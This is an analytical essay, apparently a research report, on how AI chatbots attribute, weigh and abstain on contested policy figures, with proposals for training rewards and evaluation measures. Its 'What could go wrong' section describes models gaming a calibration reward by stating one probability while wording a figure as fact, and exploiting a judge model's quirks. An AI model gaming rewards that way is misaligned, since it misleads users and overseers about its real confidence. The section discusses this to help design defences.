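> My own rough estimate is about 4,000, though anything from 800 to 20,000 is plausible. I assumed the law would have raised costs by 0.1%, instead of the 1% used for the widely quoted 40,000.

The calculation scales the institute's result in proportion to costs. Suppose the model estimates that the law would have raised costs by between 0.02% and 0.5%, or about $54 to $1,350 per worker. The geometric midpoint of that range is √(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1%, which gives 4,000 jobs. Both ends of the range are judgements, and a user who disagrees can substitute others.

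The right single number also depends on what the user will do with it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 800 and 20,000, the median is 4,000. The average is about 6,500 because the high outcomes pull it up. A user weighing expected costs against expected benefits needs the average, while one who wants a figure that is as likely to be too high as too low needs the median.

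Sometimes there is no basis for any estimate. In its fiscal note on the same law, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) said violators could face civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It declined to estimate total revenue because nobody knew how many cases officials would pursue and the penalties could vary widely. A chatbot could also decline to forecast the total, but give the user the known part of the calculation by adding that 100 violations at the maximum penalty would bring in $2 million.

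### How often models drop the speaker

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, measured lost attribution. They had three small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) rewrite 2,000 news articles, first as summaries and then as short stories told by an assigned narrator, such as a witness or a neighbour. The two models that had not written a text then judged it for six kinds of distortion. One was lost attribution, which the researchers call "claim laundering", where the rewrite keeps a claim but drops its source, such as "police said".

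On average, the judges found it in 44.9% of summaries and 34.0% of stories. A separate program, which used no AI judge, counted phrases that attribute a claim to someone. These became less frequent in the retellings, falling to 0.65 per 100 words in summaries and 0.28 in stories. At average lengths, that is about two per summary and one for every two stories.

Although the stories had fewer attributions than the summaries, they also had less lost attribution, partly because the researchers excluded changes that the narrator's role justified, as when a witness describes an event as lived experience. Summaries have no narrator, so every loss counted. The stories were also about a third shorter, and a story can't misattribute a claim it leaves out.

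The 44.9% is a rough average from three judges who differed greatly in strictness, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points. On lost attribution and the two other common faults, omitted and added content, pairs of judges disagreed in more than a third of cases, and Park and colleagues conclude only that these faults are common. They also told the judges to flag any claim that had lost its source, even an undisputed one, so turning "police said the road was closed" into "the road was closed" would count as much as turning a lobby's forecast into a fact. The share of summaries with a harmful loss is therefore probably well below 45%. The summaries averaged 304 words, so lack of space doesn't explain the losses.

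The same fault appears when people question a model about documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that models seldom invented facts or numbers, but that they presented concerns quoted from a source in a news article as their own assertions. This is hard to catch by checking a summary against the article, because a sentence that omits the attribution may not contradict anything in it.

That limits what we can learn from an otherwise encouraging study. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of political news from the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. In an average summary, the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, while 14.7% could not be verified from it. Less than 1% of all sentences were made up. But the main results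 don't separately measure lost attribution. If an article reports that a think tank predicts 40,000 lost jobs, a checker might well mark a summary that says "the law would eliminate 40,000 jobs" as supported.

The browsers also made the news sound more neutral. They summarized 72.7% of the articles with a personal tone, meaning those that emphasize the author's opinions or human-interest details, more objectively than the originals. This is usually an improvement, but when an opinion column cites a disputed figure, the heated language may be the reader's best clue that the author is taking a side. Xia and colleagues raise a similar concern but did not test how readers respond.

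Assistants did worse when they had to find the news themselves. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing sources and links to pages that did not support the claim. Gemini accounted for much of this, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of 18% for the other three.

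Six percent of answers had a significant problem separating opinion from fact, an error similar to leaving out who made a claim. Copilot, for example, told Radio-Canada as fact that US tariffs were equivalent to those of the country's trading partners. This was the White House's account of its own policy, and several economists had disputed it.

An answer should name whoever produced the number. The assistants sometimes got this wrong, too. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a finding about wildfires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London. A chatbot would make the same mistake if it attributed the figure of 30,000 lost jobs to The Colorado Sun, which only published a column repeating it.

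The broadcasters have a stake in these results. They were rating how AI assistants, which compete with them for audiences, used their journalism, and the EBU wants stricter accountability for AI companies. The prompts also included an instruction to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which may have made Gemini more likely to cite sources it had not used. But the report includes a result that favours the AI companies. In the BBC's two rounds of testing, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%.

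The study seems to have no successor on the same scale. When the EBU called for new rules on AI in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results. Smaller tests from 2026 gave more favourable results on accuracy. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions for ten weeks. None repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, but they were inconsistent about attributing claims to sources. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Those stories are easier to handle than an unverifiable figure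 because they can be shown to be false.

A system can also tie a summary to its sources as it writes. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a method that breaks each document into single claims linked to exact quotations and builds the summary only from those claims. The method revealed conflicts between sources that other systems had silently resolved. It makes a summary much easier to check, but readers still can't tell who made a claim from a reference at the end of a sentence.

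### When models withhold a verdict

When a user asks whether a figure is true, the correct answer is sometimes that nobody can tell, but chatbots rarely decline to answer. In the EBU study, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. One BBC evaluator complained that the chatbots filled gaps with explanation when they should have said "we don't know".

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. The models could rate each claim on a scale from "true" to "pants on fire" or abstain by choosing "not enough information". When a search tool supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, they typically abstained on fewer than 10% of claims.

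The tool found the right article for 97% of claims, so by the researchers' definition only about 3% lacked enough information. A model that abstained on 10% was abstaining too often, and at most three in ten of those abstentions could have been correct. Models also gave verdicts on many of the claims for which the tool had found nothing relevant, so the problem was more that they abstained on the wrong claims than that they abstained too rarely.

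The definition is imperfect because a model might know the answer from its training even when the search fails. The models are also old, with GPT-4o and o1 among the strongest. PolitiFact mostly chooses claims that its journalists can check, so we can learn little from the study about forecasts like CCIA's $600 billion, which no article could confirm or refute.

An answer that says a figure cannot be confirmed is more useful if it explains why. The model's search may have failed, a company may be keeping the data private, or, as with the budget that Congress did not choose, the evidence may never exist. Treating a failed search as evidence leads to odd conclusions. For example, when Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it concluded that the broadcaster had said he did not.

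### How editors and intelligence analysts handle it

Under Wikipedia's guidelines, editors should name the speaker in the text when a claim is an opinion or seriously contested, and state undisputed facts plainly. Attributing undisputed facts would also mislead readers. Writing that the sun will set in the west tonight "according to The New York Times" suggests that the newspaper discovered this or that others disagree. The guidelines also recommend "said" over "claimed", because "claimed" hints that the speaker is wrong. A chatbot that followed them would name the source of the figure of 40,000 lost jobs, but could state the $759 billion in federal contracts as a fact, with a link.

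News agencies are stricter about sourcing because other outlets reprint their stories and often cut them from the end. Reuters tells its journalists to give a source for every statement unless it is an established fact or clearly public knowledge. They must describe anonymous sources as precisely as they can. People similarly copy sentences out of chatbots' answers, so they may leave out a caveat that appears three paragraphs below the figure.

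The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) applies similar standards to chatbots, which should convey how certain a statement is, attribute opinions accurately and support key claims with suitable sources. However, it sorts information into fact and opinion, and many policy figures are neither. The 40,000 comes from a calculation that anyone with the same economic model could repeat, but its key input is a judgement, so either label would hide part of how the figure was produced.

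Intelligence services in NATO countries use a grading system that suits such figures better. An analyst gives the source a letter, from A for completely reliable to F if its reliability cannot be judged. The information gets a separate number, from 1 for confirmed by other sources to 5 for improbable, with 6 if its truth cannot be judged. A reader might grade CCIA as C, "fairly reliable". Its figure for federal contracts would then be C1, because official records confirm it, and its $600 billion figure would be C6. The dismissive version of the Colorado claim is wrong because it treats a figure as improbable when its truth cannot be judged.

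The two grades are hard to keep separate in practice. Studies of military analysts going back to the 1960s found that they tended to give matching grades, such as B2 or C3, as if the reliability of the source determined the quality of the information. A chatbot shouldn't print these codes, because few users would understand them, but it can still judge the source and the information separately before it writes the sentence.

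### Stakes, caveats and equal space

A detail about a figure's source belongs in the answer if it affects how likely the source would have been to publish the figure even if it were false. "CCIA, which represents large technology companies, estimates" tells readers whose interests the source represents, which bears on the number. Writing "Big Tech's lobbyists claim" instead adds only hostility.

Some true details fail that test. The Common Sense Institute's study is dated August 20, 2025, and Arnold & Porter note that the governor called a special session that month to force a decision on the law. Groups on every side publish when legislators are about to decide, so the timing is hardly evidence about the number, and mentioning it could easily make the study sound like part of a plot. The same rule has to apply to both camps. If an answer calls the Chamber of Commerce a business lobby, it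 should also mention that the Consumer Federation of America campaigns for stronger AI rules. If there is room for only one label, it is fairer to drop both.

A response that opens with four sentences on the limits of economic modelling may be accurate but useless. It should give the answer first, then only the caveats that could change the reader's conclusion. Those clearly include the 1% assumption, but not the small gap between the 40,000 and the sum of the six sectors' results.

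Even a well-attributed figure can do harm as it spreads. If each retelling has a one-in-five chance of dropping the speaker's name, then after three retellings about half of the versions (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 49%) present the number as fact. Including the assumption behind the figure may help, but it can be dropped too, as conditions were from both the Colorado and the vinyl chloride figures.

A model should therefore consider whether its answer needs the number at all. If the user asks about the FBI's $250 billion estimate of losses from counterfeiting, the answer has to explain that auditors could not trace it to any data. If the user asks only how serious counterfeiting is, the answer is better without the estimate. The Colorado figure is less clear-cut because it comes from a published calculation and the user may see it elsewhere. A general answer about the law's costs can reasonably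 include it, along with the assumption behind it.

Dividing the space fairly between the sides doesn't solve the problem either, partly because "fairly" has at least two meanings. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 models on sets of news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Their measures included whether a summary gave each political position equal space, and whether it gave each position space in proportion to its share of the source articles. The models tended to give centrist views too little space and partisan ones too much, and instructions to be fair helped some models more than others.

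Dividing a summary equally between two sides, or in proportion to how many articles support each, ignores the evidence. Suppose a search returns eight articles that repeat the figure of 40,000 lost jobs and two that question it. An equal split would give each side half the summary, while a proportional split would give four-fifths to the side repeating the figure, even if all eight articles copied the same study.

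Explaining why the numbers differ often works better than giving each side a paragraph. In the European dispute, an answer could read: "Estimates of the AI Act's cost range from about €3 billion to €31 billion over five years, mainly because the higher one applies compliance costs to all AI systems and the lower one only to the tenth that researchers assumed would be high-risk." This leaves out the quality management costs that Mueller cited in his defence, which a longer answer should include. But it shows the reader which assumption to examine, and a paragraph for each side might not.

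## How could models be trained to weigh such figures well?

A developer could put these rules about wording into a prompt, but the prompts that researchers have tried often made models warier of sound and unsound figures alike. Training changes the model itself, so careful behaviour no longer depends on a prompt. Training needs examples with known right answers and a reward that a model can't earn by doubting everything.

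### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI publishes the behavior it wants from its models in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls it a "north star", so it shows what OpenAI trains towards, not how ChatGPT already behaves. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of the early 2025 version, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty". The uncertainty rule was only a guideline, the lowest of OpenAI's levels of authority, so other instructions can easily override it.

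In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. That should help when a user asks how Colorado could replace the 40,000 jobs its AI law destroyed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes an example about attribution, in which a user asks for a sample of extremist propaganda to learn why it is harmful. The approved answer identifies the quotation as propaganda from a 1930s leaflet, while the rejected one says only that it appeared in historical materials. OpenAI therefore doesn't accept merely saying where the quotation appeared, but the example illustrates a rule about extremism that a trade group's cost estimate is unlikely to trigger.

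Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to hold calibrated beliefs even when they conflict with the positions of official bodies, and to be sceptical of unreliable sources. On contested political questions, Claude should give balanced information in neutral terms and avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Anthropic also wants Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people.

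A July 2025 executive order required US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Under the order, models must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order that December.

All three standards would probably rule out telling a user flatly that federal preemption "would save $600 billion". But these passages don't settle how much a model should adjust its own estimate in light of CCIA's, or whether a trade group that shows its calculations counts as a reliable source. A model could arguably comply by writing "CCIA estimates" and saying nothing more about the figure.

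### Why ordinary training may not teach it

A language model first learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Pradhan and Goley point out that technical language is a good sign of careful work in published writing, where the statistics are almost always internally consistent. The model therefore gets plenty of practice at recognising analytical language but hardly any at catching numbers that can't be right.

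Developers then often train the model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A rater who can't check a figure has to judge the answers by something else, such as how confident they sound. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer "the law would eliminate 40,000 jobs" to a version that mentions the untested assumption, the confident answer's reward is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher, whether or not it is true.

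Many models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A problem might state that a company with 2,400 customers kept 75% of them and ask how many stayed. Training rewards the model for answering 1,800 and would give no reward for asking where the 75% came from.

Pradhan and Goley looked for the effects of such training in OLMo 3, which has public versions from several stages. They gave each version the workplace chats in which one analyst disagrees with three other sources. The table shows how much more the model followed an analyst with a sensible method than one with mismatched jargon, and how much more it followed valid statistics than impossible ones. Both are differences in the index that runs from 0 (the other sources' average) to 1 (the analyst's number).

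| Latest stage of training | Sensitivity to method | Sensitivity to invalid numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Learning from preferences | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| A further round of reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much better at recognising a sensible method, but barely better at noticing bad numbers. The last two figures in the right-hand column are reliably above zero, so the model did learn something, but not much. When the analyst says 49% and the others average 82.3%, a difference of 0.06 moves the estimate by only 2 percentage points.

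The results don't support every part of the explanation. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models trained on human preferences may learn to reward the appearance of rigour. But the extra weight OLMo gave to an analyst who described a method and gave statistics fell from 0.61 to 0.50 after preference training. Sensitivity to method also dipped at that stage, although the paper describes it as rising throughout. The results come from one family of models, and the test measured how it treats its sources, not how confidently it writes.

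### Training that strengthened reliance on source labels

Training can also change how much a model relies on who is speaking. Automated fact-checkers often receive a reliability label with each piece of evidence, such as HIGH or LOW. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested what models do with these labels:

1. The model reads a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source's name and label.
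2. It answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. It also states its confidence and whether it wants to search for more evidence.
3. The researchers exchange the HIGH and LOW labels, leave every word of the evidence and every source's name alone, and ask again.
4. They count how often the verdict changes among pairs in which the model was at least 70% confident in one of its answers.

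One claim, that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had removed thousands of gang members, rested on two counts from the agency's own website, 5,396 and 5,872. A model returned "supports" with 95% confidence when both counts were labelled HIGH. When both were labelled LOW, its verdict changed to not enough information, its confidence fell to between 30% and 50%, and it requested another search.

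Su and colleagues wanted the confidence and the search request to respond to the labels, and they did so in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the researchers wanted the verdict to stay the same. They then trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on 311 claims. The model wrote eight answers to each claim, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward covered the format, the correct verdict and the citing of evidence, and ignored the labels. The table gives the share of confident verdicts that changed with the labels in the main test, including the results of the remedy described below:

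| Model size | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 7.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |

Ordinary training increased the larger model's reliance on the labels in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, but its effect on the smaller model was small and mixed.

One possible cause is that every training claim with a LOW source was false, so a model could earn reward by learning to associate low-rated sources with false claims. But that should have produced more switches between "supports" and "refutes", and in the larger model those fell from 4.2% of pairs to 2.6%. The whole increase came from switches to or from "not enough information". The trained model also gave that answer more often in general (26% of the time, up from 16%), perhaps because the researchers had doubled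 the share of such claims in the training set. So part of the effect may come from the model abstaining more readily, rather than from learned distrust of LOW sources.

As a simple remedy, Su and colleagues added a second copy of each labelled claim, with the labels swapped and the same correct verdict. Labels then no longer helped the model guess the verdict, but they could still affect its confidence or searches. In the smaller model, this reduced label-driven changes in four of the six settings without lowering accuracy. It also helped on claims with no labels, which the model had not seen in training.

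In the main test, the remedy produced a modest gain of about nine fewer changed verdicts among some 800 pairs, which brought the model roughly back to where it started. It did not reduce full reversals between "supports" and "refutes", and in the larger model its effect on the total number of changed verdicts was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Should a label change the verdict?

Discounting a figure because of the speaker's stake seems to break the rule that Su and colleagues trained models to follow. They chose the rule because labels can be wrong, outdated or tampered with, and because a model can express doubt through its confidence and searches, so a fixed verdict loses no information. They call the rule a design choice and accept that other choices are defensible.

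The worry about bad labels is justified. The paper's own labels came from a media-rating site, a hand-made list of about 150 websites, and rules based on the endings of web addresses. A rule that marks ".gov" addresses as reliable would have included the government page that repeated the FBI's untraceable counterfeiting figure. A general label also can't reflect a source's stake in a particular figure, because a lobby's low cost estimates would get the same label as its high ones even when the low ones deserve more trust.

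The argument that nothing is lost is weaker, because it holds only while the reduced confidence still favours the same verdict. In the earlier example, a report of a high cost justified a probability of 67% when it came from a neutral analyst but only 25% when it came from the lobby, so no single verdict fits both. The ICE case is similar, because the agency was counting its own successes. If the LOW label reflected a real problem with those counts, "not enough information" would be a reasonable answer.

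The rule does suit figures that the reader can check, such as CCIA's multiplication. It also suits summaries, because what CCIA estimated doesn't depend on how much anyone trusts CCIA. But when a figure rests only on the speaker's word, the verdict should be able to change.

Lower trust in every source weakens the evidence for a claim, but it doesn't turn that evidence into evidence against the claim. Su and colleagues are therefore right to count such reversals as errors under any rule.

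### Training for political consistency

A model trained to discount figures from interested parties could learn to discount only one side's. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this kind of bias in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, which also campaigns on AI risk. They compared how models write about 50 pairs of politically opposed subjects, including labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce, and regulation and deregulation. They used a judge model to look for 38 techniques of slanted writing, including "asymmetric skepticism", which means scrutinising claims that support one narrative while accepting the other's at face value.

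They then trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked the model to explain how good or bad some position is, and rewarded direct, substantive answers. The other half asked it to "tell me about" a topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a subtly left-wing answer and a subtly right-wing one, and a judge placed the trained model's answer on a five-point scale between them. The reward multiplied a score for balance by a score for substance:

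| Answer | Balance × substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 × 3 | 3 |

Because the scores are multiplied together, a model can't score well by being vague. Training raised the model's score on the researchers' measure of balanced rhetoric from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the commercial models they tested scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On a separate test with differently worded requests, which measured whether a model helps both political sides equally, training raised the score from 82% to 98%. By contrast, adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7's prompt made its rhetoric more balanced but its answers less helpful by about the same amount.

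The method would need changes before it could teach a model to weigh figures. It rewards answers midway between two slants, but the midpoint between a sound estimate and an unsound one is not the best estimate. Phan and colleagues recognise the general problem, since their list of techniques includes false balance, but their reward doesn't measure whether any figure is accurate. The midpoint also depends on the two reference answers. The researchers checked that these differed clearly, but that doesn't show that the point halfway between them is neutral.

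Their list also counts it as manipulation both to dwell on a source's motives and to cite a partisan think tank only by its neutral-sounding name. A short description of the source's stake, such as "a think tank that promotes free enterprise", avoids both faults if the model describes the other side's sources in the same way. If a judge model applied only the rule about motives, training could teach the model to leave out these useful descriptions.

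### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess stated with certainty earns as much as a well-judged answer. Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed a remedy in 2025. The model states a confidence q along with its answer, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

> reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The average reward is then:

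> p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

As with the Brier score, the model does best by stating its actual confidence, so that q equals p. The average reward is then p², so the model also gains by becoming more accurate and can't do well just by admitting ignorance.

A training reward is useful only where someone knows the right answer, which rules out figures like CCIA's $600 billion. Developers could train on old forecasts with known outcomes, but few such forecasts exist, and the model may already have read about the outcomes.

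### A synthetic debate

Invented debates avoid the shortage because whoever generates them also decides what is true in them. Here is one way to build an example from the earlier numbers.

A program generates a fictional rule that would cost each affected company $100,000 a year. There is a 20% chance that the rule affects 14,000 companies and costs $1.4 billion; otherwise it affects 4,000 and costs $400 million. A trade association whose members would pay says the cost will be $1.4 billion. The documents show that the association predicted high costs for 19 of 20 earlier rules that proved expensive and for 14 of 20 that proved cheap. These rates, 95% and 70%, are the same as those used for the lobby earlier, so its claim alone should raise the probability of a high cost from 20% to 25%.

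The program then writes other versions of the debate. In one, an independent audit office makes the same statement. Its record is 16 of 20 and 2 of 20, so the answer should rise to 67%. In two more, the association shows its calculation (14,000 companies × $100,000), and the documents include an official register of the companies affected. The register lists 14,000 companies in one version and only 4,000 in the other.

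The model states a probability q that the cost is high. Its reward is 1 − (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the cost really is high and 0 if it isn't. The table shows the average reward for four ways of answering:

| What the model reads | Correct probability | Always says 90% | Always says 20% | Says 5% whenever the association speaks | Weighs each figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The association's word | 25% | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
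| The audit office's word | 67% | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| The association's working, confirmed by the register | 100% | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| The association's working, contradicted by the register | 0% | 0.19 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Swapping the speaker now teaches the model when the source matters. If the audit office replaces the association as the source, the correct answer rises from 25% to 67% for an unsupported figure but stays at 100% for the confirmed calculation. Su and colleagues kept the correct verdict fixed in every swap, whereas this program recalculates it each time.

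A single debate can reward the worse answer. If the association's unsupported figure turns out to be false, an answer of 25% scores 0.94 and an answer of 5% scores almost 1. If the figure turns out to be true, 25% scores 0.44 and 5% scores only 0.10. The 25% answer scores higher only on average, so the model needs to train on many debates. Alternatively, the program could score the answer against the 25%, since it has the speakers' rates.

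The reward could also cover wording. Following Phan and colleagues, it could halve the score if the answer doesn't name both the speaker and the basis for the figure. The answer that earned 0.94 would then earn 0.47 if it dropped the association's name.

### What could go wrong

Whether the model learns blanket scepticism depends heavily on the mix of examples. Suppose the program produced only the association's unsupported figures and its contradicted calculations, in equal numbers. Always saying 20% and always distrusting the association would then each score 0.88 on average, while weighing each figure would score 0.91. Training would give the model almost no incentive to weigh each figure. This could easily happen by accident, because the program's default probabilities would produce about three false figures from the association for every true one. Its designers would therefore have to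 add more confirmed calculations.

A model may also wrongly learn to distrust a whole type of speaker. If every trade association in the training set exaggerates, the model's judgements may come to depend on the words "trade association" rather than on the associations' records. In the claims that Su and colleagues used, every LOW source came with a false claim, which shows how such a pattern can get into real data. Designers can prevent this by giving some associations excellent records and some campaigners and audit offices poor ones, and by mirroring each debate so that the exaggeration favours the other side.

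Models also find ways to earn a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. A model could report a probability of 25% where the program reads it, yet write a sentence that presents the figure as fact. One defence is to have a second model read only the sentence, guess the probability it conveys, and use that guess as q. But the trained model might learn to exploit quirks of the second one. Phan and colleagues tested for this sort of problem by scoring their model with four different judges. Gemini, the judge used in training, gave it 56.6% for balanced rhetoric, while the other three gave it between 45.2% and 61.5%. It ranked first with all four, so it had not merely learned what Gemini scores highly.

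The lessons may also not carry over to real debates, where no document lists a lobby's record on 40 earlier rules. Later training examples could state only the lobby's stake, so that the model has to infer the rest. Both training studies above used fairly small models, and the source-label remedy already stopped working between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The developer's own stake is the hardest risk to remove, because AI companies are parties to the debates over preemption and state AI laws and also choose the training examples, judges and rewards. Invented debates help because no real company wins or loses in them, but it still matters how often the developer assumes each side makes false claims. Suppose a developer assumed that trade associations warn of high costs for half of all cheap rules, while campaigners call 95% of expensive rules cheap. The model would learn to raise a 20% probability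 that a rule is expensive to 32% when industry warned of high costs, and to ignore campaigners who called the rule cheap, even though no single example would look biased.

Governments have the same conflict when they define neutrality for the models they buy. The 2025 executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and calling it a dogma is a position in a political dispute. Developers could reduce the problem by basing the speakers' rates on past forecasts with known outcomes, and by publishing the program so that industry groups and their critics can rerun it with other rates.

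## How could this behaviour be measured?

Developers need more than one score to check whether they have trained a model to weigh figures well. A model could score highly on rejecting bad figures by doubting everything, or on fairness to both sides by ignoring who is speaking. Four measurements together cover most of the behaviour, because a model that does well on one by taking a shortcut usually does badly on another.

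### Four measurements

The *update error* compares a model's change of mind with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the same starting point:

> update error = average of |model's new probability − Bayesian probability|

If the lobby reports a high cost 95% of the time when the cost is high and 70% of the time when it isn't, its report should move a model's probability of a high cost from 20% to 25%, or from 30% to 37%. A model that moves from 20% to 40% is off by 15 percentage points. Nobody knows how often a real lobby reports a high cost when the cost isn't high, but a tester can accept a range of answers, such as the 20% to 32% worked out earlier for a model starting at 20%, and count only answers outside it as errors.

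The *discernment gap* shows whether a model can tell good figures from bad ones:

> discernment gap = average trust in sound figures − average trust in unsound figures

Trust here means the probability the model assigns to a figure being roughly right. If a model gives an estimate instead of a probability, trust could be measured with something like Pradhan and Goley's Source Preference Index. A figure is sound if its data and method support it, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

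The *swap gap* comes from a speaker swap between opposed parties with equal stakes:

> swap gap = average of (probability after party A's claim − probability after party B's identical claim)

The gap should be zero if the parties also have equal knowledge and equally good records. The tester should choose claims that both parties would like people to believe. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Federation of America would both like people to believe that a law forcing advocacy groups to name their donors would cost each group $200,000 a year. If they both said instead that an AI rule would be expensive, the Chamber would be arguing for its own side and the Federation against its own, so a good model should treat the two statements differently. The tester should also report the average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction, because a model that favoured business on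 taxes and campaigners on pollution could otherwise have an average gap of zero.

The *attribution rate* covers wording:

> attribution rate = contested claims restated with their speaker ÷ all contested claims restated

One measure is the percentage of contested claims in a model's answer that the model attributes to whoever made them. Undisputed claims are excluded because they don't need attribution. A model could score 100% by omitting the figures it would otherwise leave unattributed, so the tester should also record how many of the source's contested claims appear in the answer.

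### Three invented models

Suppose a test contains 100 sound figures, of which 90 are right, and 100 unsound ones, of which 10 are right. A careful reader would trust the sound figures 90% and the unsound ones 10%. Here is how three invented models might do, counting a figure as rejected if the model trusts it less than 50%:

| | Credulous | Sceptical of everything | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
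| Trust in sound figures | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Trust in unsound figures | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Unsound figures rejected | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Update error | 40 points | 40 points | 10 points |
| Discernment gap | 0 points | 0 points | 60 points |
| Swap gap | 0 points | 0 points | 4 points |
| Attribution rate | 30% | 100% | 90% |

A test that counted only rejected bad figures would give the sceptical model the same score as the discerning one, although the sceptical model also rejects all 100 sound figures. The sceptical model even scores best on attribution and on the swap gap, because it rejects figures from every side equally. Only the update error and the discernment gap reveal its failure to tell sound figures from bad ones.

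Those two measurements also have weaknesses. The credulous and sceptical models have the same update error, so the tester needs to note whether the errors run high or low. The discernment gap rewards overconfidence. A model that trusted every sound figure 100% and every unsound one 0% would have a gap of 100 points, when the evidence justifies only 80. Setting a minimum standard for each measurement makes more sense than averaging them, because in an average a perfect swap gap could make up for a complete lack of discernment.

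### Where the right answers come from

Three of the four measurements require someone to know how much trust a figure deserves, which is hard when nobody can check the figure. There are three main substitutes for this knowledge, each with a different weakness.

The most realistic test cases are old forecasts with known outcomes, such as the official cost estimates for workplace safety rules. But a model may have read how they turned out, so if it rates the 1974 vinyl chloride estimate as too high, it may be recalling the outcome rather than judging the estimate. A tester can first ask for the actual cost without showing the forecast, then drop the cases the model gets right. This won't catch every case the model has read about, because even a vague memory that industry exaggerated about vinyl chloride could help it. It also shrinks an already small set of cases.

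Invented cases with a hidden value, like the synthetic debates for training, solve the memory problem and have an exact Bayesian answer, but they are artificial. They can also test figures that will never have an outcome. In the village experiment by Guan, the two forecasters with good and bad records also gave explanations for local events, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever. The models never learned the true cause, so no answer could be marked right or wrong. Guan measured something else:

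> source contrast = belief when the better forecaster gives the explanation − belief when the worse one does

Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credit for explanations that involved natural causes. A policy version of the test could describe a trade group's record of estimating costs that were later measured, then ask the model about the group's estimate of a cost that will never be measured.

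Live forecasts avoid both memory and artificiality. The model states a probability today, for instance that a new rule will cost more than its official estimate, and the tester computes the Brier score when the outcome arrives. The drawback is delay. In the earlier Brier example, the model that said 80% and 20% scored 0.16, and the one that said 100% and 0% scored 0.20. The difference between their scores on a single claim has a standard deviation of 0.16, so it takes about 64 resolved forecasts before the average difference of 0.04 is twice its standard error:

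> (2 × 0.16 / 0.04)² = 64

A project that found 20 suitable forecasts a year would need more than three years, and the developer would have replaced both models by then. Live forecasts are therefore better for checking whether the quicker tests predict anything than for choosing between models.

### Learn2Discern

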